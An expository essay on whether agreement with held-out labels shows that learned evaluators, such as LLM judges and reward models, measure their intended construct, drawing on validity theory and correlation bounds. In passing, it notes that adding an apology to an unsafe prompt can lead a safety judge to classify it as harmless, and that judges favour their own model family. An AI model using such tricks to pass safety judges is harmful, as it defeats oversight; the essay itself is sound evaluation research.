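# Construct validity of learned evaluators: does agreement with held-out labels show that a model measures the intended quantity?

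## What is a learned evaluator, and how is it usually checked?

A learned evaluator is a model, trained on data or instructed by a prompt, whose output people use as a score or verdict on something else, such as a student's essay, a chatbot's answer or the condition of a machine. Testing organisations, AI developers and engineers build these models where human judgement or direct measurement is too slow, too expensive or physically difficult. To show that a model works, they usually report how closely its outputs match held-out labels, which are labels they did not use in training.

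A construct is the quantity or attribute that people want a score to capture, such as helpfulness, writing ability, health need or temperature. An examiner cannot measure a student's writing ability directly, so they use an operationalisation, a concrete procedure or label that stands in for the construct. An example is the mark that two trained raters give to an essay written in thirty minutes. A learned evaluator is trained only on the labels, not on the construct itself.

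### Four examples

The automated essay scorer is probably the most familiar learned evaluator. A testing organisation collects essays that human raters have marked against a rubric, trains a model to reproduce the marks, and uses the model to grade new essays, alone or alongside a person. The construct is writing ability, the labels are the raters' marks, and the score may determine a student's grade or course placement.

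An LLM judge may need no training of its own, because a researcher can prompt a general-purpose language model to rate or compare outputs in place of a human rater. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lubos and colleagues gave Llama-2 a description of a software project and one of its written requirements, and asked for a yes or no on whether the requirement had a particular quality. The construct was the quality of the requirement, and researchers would use the model's verdict to assess requirements without an expert. The labels were experts' verdicts, used only to check the model's. The model agreed with the experts moderately well on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones.

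A reward model is a learned evaluator trained on preference labels, which record which of two responses a person chose. The construct is usually some version of response quality or helpfulness. Developers use the reward model to train another model or to select that model's outputs. They can also use it to rank models. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 leading language models using a reward model's scores in place of human votes. The reward model came from LM Arena, a platform where people vote between chatbot answers, and was trained on more than five million human preferences.

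Learned evaluators can also be trained on physical measurements instead of human judgments. Operators of hydroelectric generators need to know how hot the rotor is, because heat wears it out and limits how the generator can safely run, but rotation and electrical hazards make the temperature hard to measure directly. In *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins*, Pham, Zemouri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer rotor temperature from operating signals that the plant already records. The labels were direct readings from one instrumented generating unit, and the aim is to monitor hot spots on machines with few or no rotor sensors. On the unit that supplied the training data, 93.5% of the measured temperatures fell inside the model's 95% intervals. On another unit the share dropped to 65%, and the model tended to overestimate. The drop could be detected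 only because the second unit also had direct readings. Pham and colleagues attribute it to differences between the two datasets, since even machines of identical design can behave differently and their measuring systems can differ in sensitivity.

The maker of a conventional thermometer picks a physical effect, such as the expansion of a liquid, and calibrates it. By contrast, Žliobaitė (2026) points out in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that a learned instrument's mapping from raw signals to degrees results from the training data, the type of model and the loss function. No designer specified that mapping, so developers depend heavily on whatever outside check they run.

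### Why people build them

The usual reason for using a learned evaluator is the cost of human evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) regarded human evaluation as the gold standard for chatbots but also as "exceptionally slow and costly". In the ranking exercise by Li and colleagues, 18 models each answered 1,300 open-ended prompts. Comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt by hand would take nearly 199,000 human votes, and more if each pair needed several voters. The reward model needed 23,400 scores, one per answer, each from a single pass through the network.

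Training raises the demand further. A developer who wants a language model to become more helpful can have it generate responses, score them, adjust the model towards the higher-scoring ones, and repeat. A reward model can score responses fast enough for this loop, but human raters can't. The score then becomes a proxy objective, a measurable target that the developer optimises in place of the quantity people care about. Žliobaitė treats proxy objectives and learned evaluators together, since both are typically justified by their agreement with held-out labels.

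### How a reward model learns from preferences

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out the standard recipe. The developer starts from an existing language model and adds a final layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number, the reward *r*. Each training example contains a prompt, a response that a person chose and a response that the person rejected. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one example is

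loss = −ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ converts the gap between the two rewards into a probability that the chosen response is preferred. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the rewards of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and it pushes hardest when the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

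The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. The training procedure also doesn't specify helpfulness, so if raters chose longer answers for their length, the model would learn to give longer answers higher rewards.

To measure held-out accuracy, the developer takes preference pairs not used in training and calculates the share in which the chosen response receives the higher reward, counting a tie as half. On 200 such pairs, 150 correct orderings, 10 ties and 40 wrong orderings would give an accuracy of 155/200, or 77.5%. Guessing would give 50% on average. The size of the gap between the two rewards, which matters in training, does not affect accuracy.

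By this measure, the reward model that Li and colleagues used picked the same winner as the human voters in 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the subject. A publicly available reward model did so in 57% to 71% of the same pairs. Both ranges exclude pairs that the voters called a tie, and the 88% figure, for mathematics, is based on 120 pairs.

### The usual validation, step by step

Developers usually check LLM judges by the same routine. They collect human ratings on a sample of items, combine them into one label per item, and compare the judge's agreement with those labels to the agreement between the human raters. If the two are close, they use the judge to score the remaining items. Baltes and colleagues make validation against human judgement one of their eight guidelines for software engineering research.

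Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, followed this routine more carefully than most. Their benchmark contains 118 problems in which language models propose equations for scientific data, and LLM judges produce three of its scores. The first judge checks an equation against a list of scientific requirements, such as a quantity never becoming negative. The second grades, on five levels, how much of a hidden equation a model has recovered. The third checks for memorisation by deciding whether an equation that a model wrote without seeing any data has the same form as the published one.

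For each judge, the team drew 135 items, 15 from each of nine language models, and spread them across the judge's range of verdicts to include borderline cases. Five researchers with scientific training labelled every item without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The human label was the majority vote, or the median if there was no majority.

The next step needs a statistic. Percentage agreement is the obvious choice, but it flatters raters whenever one answer dominates. Take an invented case. Two raters each accept 90% of 200 items, and they agree on 85% of them. Had each accepted items at that rate without looking, both would have accepted 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both would have rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this part:

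κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. This low figure is a fairer summary than the 85% raw agreement because each rater rejected 20 items, but only 5 of those were the same. If one rater replaced the other, three quarters of the items the other rejected would be missed.

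Huang and colleagues reported both statistics. For the five-level score, they used a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores, so a small disagreement lowers kappa only slightly.

| What the judge decides | Exact agreement with the experts' label | Kappa, judge and experts' label | Kappa, pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same form as the published equation | 89% | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
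| Scientific requirements met | 92% | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Share of hidden equation recovered | 66.7% | 0.84 (weighted) | 0.74 to 0.90 (weighted) |

The bottom row is less alarming than it looks, because 98.5% of those verdicts fell within one level of the experts' label. In every row, the judge's kappa falls within the range that the experts reached with one another, so the team used the judges for the whole benchmark. The memorisation judge alone assessed five equations for each of 14 language models on each of 118 problems. That makes 8,260 verdicts, which the team trusted on the basis of 135 checked ones. The checked sample covered nine models, so it included nothing from at least five of the 14.

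This is good evidence that the judges can replace these experts at these tasks, though the comparison slightly favors the judges. A majority vote of five people is a steadier target than a single colleague because it smooths out individual mistakes. The judge's agreement with each expert separately is a like-for-like comparison, and it is still respectable, ranging from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three scores. On scientific requirements, the judge's agreement is at the bottom of the human range.

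For that score, the experts used the same checklist as the judge, marking each requirement as met or unmet. The construct is scientific validity, operationalised as the share of requirements met. A kappa of 0.82 shows that the judge and experts largely agree on which requirements are met, but not that the checklist contains the right requirements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that requirements drawn from the literature may leave out some that matter.

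### "As good as another human"

The comparison with human–human agreement is widely accepted largely because of a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite for it. The study introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. Six language models answered the questions, and GPT-4, then the strongest judge available to the team, compared the answers in pairs. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, also compared answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes.

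Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong LLM judge could approximate human preferences about as well as another person could, and at far lower cost. Their argument is sensible, because if the alternative to an LLM judge is one more human rater, the agreement that rater would reach is the natural standard.

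The headline figure excludes ties, and with them every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. This removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the voters. The figures above also cover only the first part of each question. On the second part, with ties included, the voters agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with them, at 67% to 66%. Agreement also depended on which models were paired, ranging from about 70% when the two were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was plainly better, so almost any judge would score well on a test set made up mostly of uneven pairs.

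GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans, compared with 81% between humans, also does not show that GPT-4 is the better judge. Suppose each person departs from the majority view independently and equally often. If two people agree 81% of the time, each departs from the majority about 11% of the time, so a judge that always gave the majority answer would match a randomly chosen person about 89% of the time. We would expect a figure like GPT-4's 85% from a judge that follows the majority fairly well.

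The 85% agreement was, however, well above chance. Random judges would agree on half of the untied comparisons, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.17 for the same agreement in the invented example.

The construct in this study was human preference, and the labels were human preferences, so the gap between construct and labels was about as small as it ever gets. The gap is wider when someone interprets the same verdicts as a measure of accuracy or helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues noted that their single verdict combined accuracy, relevance and creativity.

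### Reliability and validity

Every figure so far describes how well two sets of ratings match. This is closely related to reliability, which is how consistently a procedure gives the same result when repeated, either by the same rater on another day or by a different rater. A judge that contradicts itself is a poor measure of any quantity. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised this to 77.5%. They did not make the new prompt their default, partly because of its cost and partly because greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy.

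A thermometer stuck at 20 °C is perfectly reliable but measures nothing. It gives the same reading every time, in every room and for every user. If someone tested it only in a room kept close to 20 °C, its readings would match those of a working thermometer all day.

Kappa offers some protection here. If the task is to label each hour as comfortable or not, the stuck thermometer always gives "comfortable", and its kappa is 0 however often that label is right. But a high kappa would not rule out a device that converts the time of day into degrees. Over a summer, its readings would rise towards mid-afternoon and fall overnight, much as the temperature does. They would reliably agree with held-out readings from that summer well beyond chance, even though no part of the device responds to heat. The device lacks construct validity, meaning evidence and theory that support reading its output as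 a measurement of temperature.

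## When does a score measure what it is said to measure?

The time-of-day device clearly does not measure temperature once we know how it works. It is harder to say in general what separates a measurement from a well-informed guess, and psychologists have argued about this for most of a century. An invented case makes their accounts of validity easier to compare. A company prompts an LLM judge to score a chatbot's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. On 500 held-out answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the average ratings of trained raters. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect rising straight-line relationship between scores and ratings, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) Does the judge measure helpfulness?

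### Agreement with a criterion

The oldest account treats correlation as sufficient for validity. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, the psychologist Walter Bingham defined validity in 1937 as a test's correlation with "some other objective measure of that which the test is used to measure". Psychologists call this other measure the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes two kinds of criterion study. In a predictive study the criterion is measured later, as when an employer tests applicants and then waits to see how well they work. In a concurrent study the test and the criterion are measured at about the same time, often because the test is proposed as a cheaper substitute. Agreement with held-out labels is concurrent evidence, with the raters' labels as the criterion.

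Agreement with held-out labels is sometimes all the evidence needed. An employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks will still use a block test if it predicts good work. Similarly, if the company only wants to know what its raters would say about similar answers, a correlation of 0.80 shows how well the judge will predict their ratings.

If the company reads the scores as helpfulness, the ratings need validating too. It could check them against users' reports of whether an answer solved their problem. But users can be wrong about that, especially with medical or legal advice, so their reports also need checking. Cronbach and Meehl use the phrase "infinite frustration" for having to check every standard against a more ultimate one.

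They also doubt that the criterion should be the standard for judging the test. In one of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a figure are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, and only habit makes it part of the standard.

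### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl avoid the regress by no longer looking for a single criterion. They hold that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them. No single prediction defines the construct, so none needs to be beyond doubt.

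They illustrate this with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told that they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that correlation fully describes its validity. If someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it matters that X might instead measure academic ambition. Further studies then find that X correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The low correlations count as much as the high ones because they make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

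For the helpfulness judge, the raters' scores would be one part of such a network. A theory of helpfulness should also predict that correcting a factual error raises the score, that users who receive high-scoring answers ask fewer follow-up questions, and that changing only the tone has little effect on the score.

Cronbach and Meehl show how a few correlations can put rough limits on how much of a test's variation comes from the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, a supposed creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge owes at least 16% of its reliable variation to something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%, which puts the share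 between 36% and 84%.

By the same calculation, the judge's correlation of 0.80 with the ratings suggests that helpfulness accounts for at least 64% of the variation in its scores. Suppose the company now asks editors to rate the same answers for polish, meaning fluent prose and tidy layout, and the judge's scores correlate 0.90 with polish. If polish is independent of helpfulness, at least 81% of the variation is irrelevant, which leaves at most 19% for helpfulness. The two limits contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions must be false, which the company could not have learned from the 0.80 correlation alone. Either the more polished answers in this sample also tended to be more helpful, or the original raters rewarded polish as well as helpfulness, or both.

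An experiment could tell the possibilities apart. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, if coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The company can coach an answer in a similar way, by having an editor polish it without changing its content.

In this account, agreement with a criterion still matters, but mostly when a test is new. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would by then trust the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held the child back. Researchers might likewise come to trust an LLM judge over the raters who first validated it.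 The judge would first have to predict other things that depend on helpfulness, such as whether users solved their problems, better than the raters do.

### From score to decision

Samuel Messick shifted attention from the test to what people conclude from it. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores and the actions based on it. The company might use the judge to forecast ratings, to tell customers how helpful its chatbot is, or to decide which version to release. Each use needs its own support, because the judge could be adequate for one and useless for another.

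Messick names two ways scores go wrong. An assessment may leave out part of the construct, as a judge would if it ignored whether an answer was true. Its scores may also vary with things outside the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a science test with difficult wording underestimates what poor readers know about science. A judge that rewards polish likewise underrates a model that gives correct answers in clumsy sentences.

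What counts as irrelevant depends on how people define the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematics could contaminate scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Polish may be part of helpfulness if clear layout helps a user follow instructions. The company has to decide whether it is before it can interpret the correlation of 0.90.

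Messick also includes the consequences of testing in validity, which is probably the most disputed part of his account. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word then covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. For example, evidence that the judge measures helpfulness would not show that the company should release the higher-scoring model, which might also be more dangerous. But Messick's position is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. He counts a bad consequence against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as an irrelevant demand that lowers some people's scores.

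This is a lot to investigate, and the educational researcher Michael Kane offered a way to set priorities. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the literature explained how to collect evidence better than it explained which evidence a given case required. He proposed writing out the argument that leads from a score to a decision, then testing its most doubtful assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* sets out the four inferences in such an argument. For the helpfulness judge, they would be as follows.

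- Scoring turns an observation into a number. The company assumes that an answer given 7 out of 10 deserves a 7 under its instructions.
- Generalisation extends the score to the other tasks that the test might reasonably have included. The company assumes that the chatbot would average about the same on a different 500 prompts of the same kind.
- Extrapolation takes the score as a sign of performance outside the test. The company assumes that a higher-scoring chatbot gives real users more help.
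- Implications connect the score to an action, such as releasing the new version.

The correlation of 0.80 mainly supports the scoring step. If the 500 answers are a fair sample, it also somewhat supports generalisation, but it does not directly support the last two steps. The most useful next study would therefore follow some users to find out whether higher-scoring answers helped them, even if collecting another thousand ratings would be easier.

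The method depends on the quality of the written argument, which can leave out an assumption. Kane later illustrated the method with a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick noticed that the argument had not addressed whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, as the total score allowed. A single helpfulness score has the same problem, since a pleasant style can offset a dangerous error.

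### What makes the score vary?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Researchers need evidence to find out whether a test is valid, but its validity is distinct from that evidence, just as the truth of a claim is distinct from a good argument for it.

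Borsboom argues in the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* that no correlation is enough to show that a score measures a particular quantity. The loudness of thunder probably correlates almost perfectly with the intensity of lightning, because both depend on the severity of the electrical discharge and its distance from the observer. Someone who records the loudness can therefore predict the intensity very well, but has still measured only the loudness. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, the same as the correlation between the judge and the raters, but bathroom scales do not measure height.

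A measurement can also be good when the correlation is missing. If every rod in a box is the same length, a metre stick's readings cannot correlate with length, because length does not vary. The stick is still measuring length, which is consistent with the causal account because the stick would have given a different reading if a rod had been longer.

Borsboom also objects that few psychological theories are precise enough for a nomological network to pick out a single attribute. If intelligence were defined as whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, many other attributes would fit the definition. The problem is at least as serious for helpfulness, since "whatever raters like and users come back for" could equally describe flattery or entertainment.

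Borsboom points out that choosing test items to predict an outcome conflicts with choosing them to measure an attribute. Items that measure the same attribute tend to correlate, so each adds little to a prediction that already includes the others. A tester who wants the best prediction will therefore prefer items that add separate information, and these will often measure different things. Training a learned evaluator to match labels is also a prediction problem, so the same conflict arises.

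### A judge that works through a correlate

Suppose the company runs the editing experiment and finds that only polish changes the judge's scores. Correcting an error without improving the prose leaves them the same. The correlation with the ratings is still 0.80, because the stronger models in the sample wrote answers that were both more polished and more helpful. The accounts now lead to different conclusions.

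| Account | What validity requires | Verdict on the polish judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion validity | Scores agree with an accepted criterion | Valid for predicting ratings of similar answers |
| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores behave as a theory of helpfulness predicts | Supported by the ratings at first, then refuted by the experiment |
| Messick | Evidence supports the stated interpretation and use | Acceptable for forecasting ratings, but not for claims about helpfulness |
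| Kane | Each inference from score to decision holds | The argument fails at extrapolation, if not earlier |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Helpfulness exists and its variations cause variations in the scores | Never valid for helpfulness, whatever the correlation |

The causal verdict seems right to me about what is wrong with the judge. The phrase "never valid" matters because the fault was present before the company ran its experiment. The other accounts are more useful for finding the fault. Checking the prediction that scores will rise when someone corrects an error effectively tests whether helpfulness has any influence on them.

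A measure can work through something other than the attribute when the attribute causes that other thing. A mercury thermometer, for example, measures temperature through the expansion of mercury, and it works because heat causes the expansion. In the company's sample, however, greater helpfulness did not cause greater polish; the model's capability produced both.

The causal account is less satisfying if the judge improves slightly. Suppose a new prompt makes the judge deduct a tenth of a point for a serious error, while polish can still change the score by five points. Helpfulness now has some effect on the scores, so on this account the judge is valid. Borsboom accepts this sort of result. He holds that validity does not come in degrees and that how well a test measures is a separate, technical matter. This keeps the concept simple, but the company still has almost all of its original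 problem, which Messick's idea of irrelevant variance describes better.

The account also requires helpfulness to exist as an attribute, but "helpfulness" may be only a convenient label for a combination of accuracy, relevance and clarity. Borsboom discusses socioeconomic status, which researchers often calculate from income, education and neighbourhood, and argues that they are constructing an index rather than measuring an attribute. If helpfulness is like this, the company can still ask whether the judge measures accuracy, but it has to choose how much accuracy should count towards helpfulness.

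### Is helpfulness a quantity?

The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a more basic objection since the 1990s. He argues that psychologists routinely assume that mental attributes are quantitative, as length is, and seldom test the assumption. Length is quantitative because lengths add up, as when two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod. Researchers cannot use a high correlation to test whether a mental attribute has this sort of structure, because they calculate the correlation from numbers they have already assigned.

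Reward models rely on the assumption, and developers can check it. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, if people choose answer A over B 88% of the time, the reward gap between the two is about 2. If people also choose B over C 88% of the time, the gap between A and C must be about 4, and people should choose A over C about 98% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, no single set of rewards can fit all three results.

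Even with a good fit, Michell's supporters could reply that the structure might be a property of the voters' inconsistency rather than of helpfulness. The size of each gap comes from how often people disagree, so if everyone always chose the more helpful answer, the votes would show the order of the answers but not the distances between them.

Many uses need only an order, and the two conditions of Borsboom and colleagues don't require an attribute to be quantitative. A judge that picks the better of two answers doesn't need a unit of helpfulness. But the answers have no consistent order if people prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity. A company that averages scores from 1 to 10 also assumes that a rise from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a rise from 8 to 9. Michell's objection applies most strongly to such averages.

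### Validation without a theory

*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) defends the logic of construct validation but criticises how researchers apply it. The paper examines well-being questionnaires, whose developers mostly check that the items correlate with one another and that the total scores correlate plausibly with other variables. Nearly everything in well-being research correlates with nearly everything else, so very different measures can pass these checks. For example, people's evaluations of their lives correlate more strongly with income, while their reported feelings correlate more strongly with things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Statistics cannot show which of these patterns a good measure of well-being should have.

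Their other example is PANAS, a 20-item questionnaire that asks people whether they feel "attentive", "alert" or "proud" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and shortened it using factor analysis, which groups items by their correlations. They kept the words that were statistically distinctive and did not use a theory of well-being to choose them. In the same way, a rubric for helpfulness might include "well organised" because raters apply it consistently, and leave out "correct" because raters often cannot tell whether an answer is correct.

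Alexandrova and Haybron want validation to include what they call normative validity, meaning that a measure should respect what is important about its construct. A critic could object that philosophers disagree about well-being, so researchers who waited for an agreed theory would never measure anything. Alexandrova and Haybron concede the disagreement and ask only that researchers discuss why the construct matters, and that a measure lose credit if no theory gives its construct any importance. This modest demand is close to Cronbach and Meehl's original one, that researchers state their theory clearly enough for others to reject it.

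### Measurement theory reaches machine learning

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought much of this work into machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many harms from computational systems arise from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, and they divided construct validity into seven parts. These concern whether scores look plausible, cover the whole construct, agree with other measures of it, avoid capturing other constructs, predict related outcomes, support known hypotheses and have acceptable consequences. The list draws fairly directly on Messick, and engineers can work through it item by item.

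Wallach and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced. They adapted a scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which separates four levels. For the company's judge, the background concept is everything people might mean by "helpful". The systematised concept is the definition the company adopts, such as "lets the user complete the task correctly without further help". The measure is the prompt with its scale from 1 to 10, and the score is the 7 that an answer receives. Developers often write the measure without first choosing a definition, so nobody can say whether polish is relevant.

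In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to LLM judges. They identified four assumptions in commonly cited papers: that LLMs can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, allow evaluation to scale, and are cost-effective. The review was qualitative and did not aim to be exhaustive, so it is better evidence that influential papers make these assumptions than of how often the assumptions fail.

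Their criticism of the first assumption applies directly to label agreement. Early studies defended LLM judges by showing that their scores correlated with human ratings, which Chehbouni and colleagues class as convergent evidence. That argument faces the old problem of criterion regress, because the human ratings must already be validated. Often they are not, because researchers in the field define their criteria inconsistently and give annotators vague instructions.

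Human annotators and LLM judges may even answer different questions. Annotators for SummEval, a widely used benchmark of text summaries, rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested LLM judges on this benchmark. One repeated the original definition of fluency but confused it with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another used its own definition and a three-point scale, and the third gave no definition. A judge's scores can still correlate well with the annotators' ratings, but this shows only that answers to related questions are correlated.

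The studies that Chehbouni and colleagues collect give evidence against the second assumption, that LLMs are capable evaluators. LLMs often apply a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Adding an apology to an unsafe prompt can lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues treat many of these biases as failures of reliability, which I think understates them. By their own definition, random errors concern reliability and systematic errors concern validity, so a judge that always favours longer answers has a validity problem.

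On the third assumption, LLM judges can produce more verdicts than people can. But developers now use related models to generate training data, train a system and then evaluate it. Judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, so the system's scores may rise for reasons unrelated to quality. Judges may also have memorised the public benchmarks that researchers use to validate them, although Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much this inflates the results.

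The fourth assumption is mostly true, and they accept that LLM judges generally cost less than human raters. Their objection concerns wider consequences, including lost income for crowdworkers, energy use and social bias, which they discuss as "consequential validity". Messick rejected the idea that this is a separate type of validity. On the narrower position, a consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement. The harm done by a judge that marks answers down for mentioning a particular identity therefore counts, but the crowdworkers' lost income does not, because they would lose it even if the judge measured helpfulness perfectly.

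## How much can a high agreement score prove?

If the ratings measured helpfulness perfectly, the company's correlation of 0.80 between judge and raters would mean that helpfulness accounts for at least 64% of the variation in the judge's scores. But if the raters try to record helpfulness but do so imperfectly, so that their ratings correlate 0.70 with it, the guaranteed share drops to less than 2%.

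### What the labels leave open

To see why, rescale the evaluator's scores E, the labels L and the construct C so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If E correlates *a* with L, and L correlates *b* with C, we can split E and C into a part that the labels predict and a remainder:

E = *a*L + √(1 − *a*²) U

C = *b*L + √(1 − *b*²) V

Here U is the part of the evaluator's scores that the labels do not predict, and V is the part of the construct that the labels miss. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither correlates with L. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging gives

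r(E, C) = *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) × r(U, V).

A validation study estimates *a* but gives no information about r(U, V), which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The evaluator's correlation with the construct therefore lies between *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). *When is correlation transitive?* derives these limits by treating correlations as inner products, and proves that some combination of variables attains each limit.

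With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.7, the limits are 0.56 ± 0.43, or about 0.13 to 0.99. For example, helpfulness and polish might be unrelated, and raters might respond about equally to both, so that their ratings correlate 0.70 with helpfulness and 0.71 with polish. One judge could then measure helpfulness almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, while another responds almost entirely to polish and correlates only 0.13 with helpfulness. Both would correlate 0.80 with the ratings. More held-out labels would make the 0.80 more precise but would not separate the two judges, because the range does not come from sampling error.

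| Evaluator and labels (*a*) | Labels and construct (*b*) | Lowest possible | If r(U, V) = 0 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the evaluator matches the labels fairly well and the labels match the construct fairly well, yet the evaluator could still correlate slightly negatively with the construct. When *a* and *b* are both positive, the evaluator is certain to correlate positively with the construct only if *ab* is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling *a*²*b*² reduces this condition to *a*² + *b*² > 1. The company's judge has *a* = 0.8, so the ratings would have to correlate more than 0.6 with helpfulness to meet it.

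Similarly, if a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts matches 90% of the labels, and 90% of the labels are correct, the judge could be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. It is right 80% of the time if all its disagreements with the labels fall on items where the label was correct, and 100% if they all fall on items where the label was wrong.

An assumption about r(U, V) would narrow the range. If the judge's departures from the ratings are uncorrelated with what the raters missed, the correlation with helpfulness is *ab*, or 0.56. If r(U, V) lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the range is 0.43 to 0.69. Assuming zero would be justified if the departures were purely random, but a learned evaluator's seldom are. If the judge is more accurate about medicine than the raters, it will tend to depart from their ratings in the right direction, which makes r(U, V) positive. If it favors polished answers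 even more than they do, r(U, V) will be negative. The existing ratings can't show which is more likely, so the company would need new evidence about helpfulness, which it could get by asking an expert to examine answers on which the judge and the raters disagree.

### Noisy labels set a ceiling

Inconsistent raters also limit how high the agreement figure can go. In classical test theory, each label is the sum of a stable part and a random error. The labels' reliability is the share of their variance due to the stable part. If the reliability is 0.64, even a measure that captured the stable part perfectly would correlate with the labels at only √0.64 = 0.80. The company's 0.80 might therefore be the best result any judge could achieve with these raters.

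A correlation of 0.90 with the same labels would be suspicious. It could come from luck in a small test set, or the estimate of reliability could be too low. Otherwise, the judge must be predicting some of the raters' errors. This can happen when the same few people label both the training data and the held-out data. If one of them marks down every answer with bullet points, the judge can learn the same mistake, which raises its agreement with the held-out labels.

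Errors that all raters share are harder to notice because they do not lower the reliability. Suppose that 49% of the variance in the ratings comes from helpfulness, 15% from a shared liking for polish, and 36% from random error. The reliability is still 0.64, since a fresh set of raters would have the same liking. A perfect measure of helpfulness would correlate 0.70 with the ratings, while a judge that also reproduced the raters' liking for polish would reach 0.80, so the company would choose the judge that measures helpfulness less accurately.

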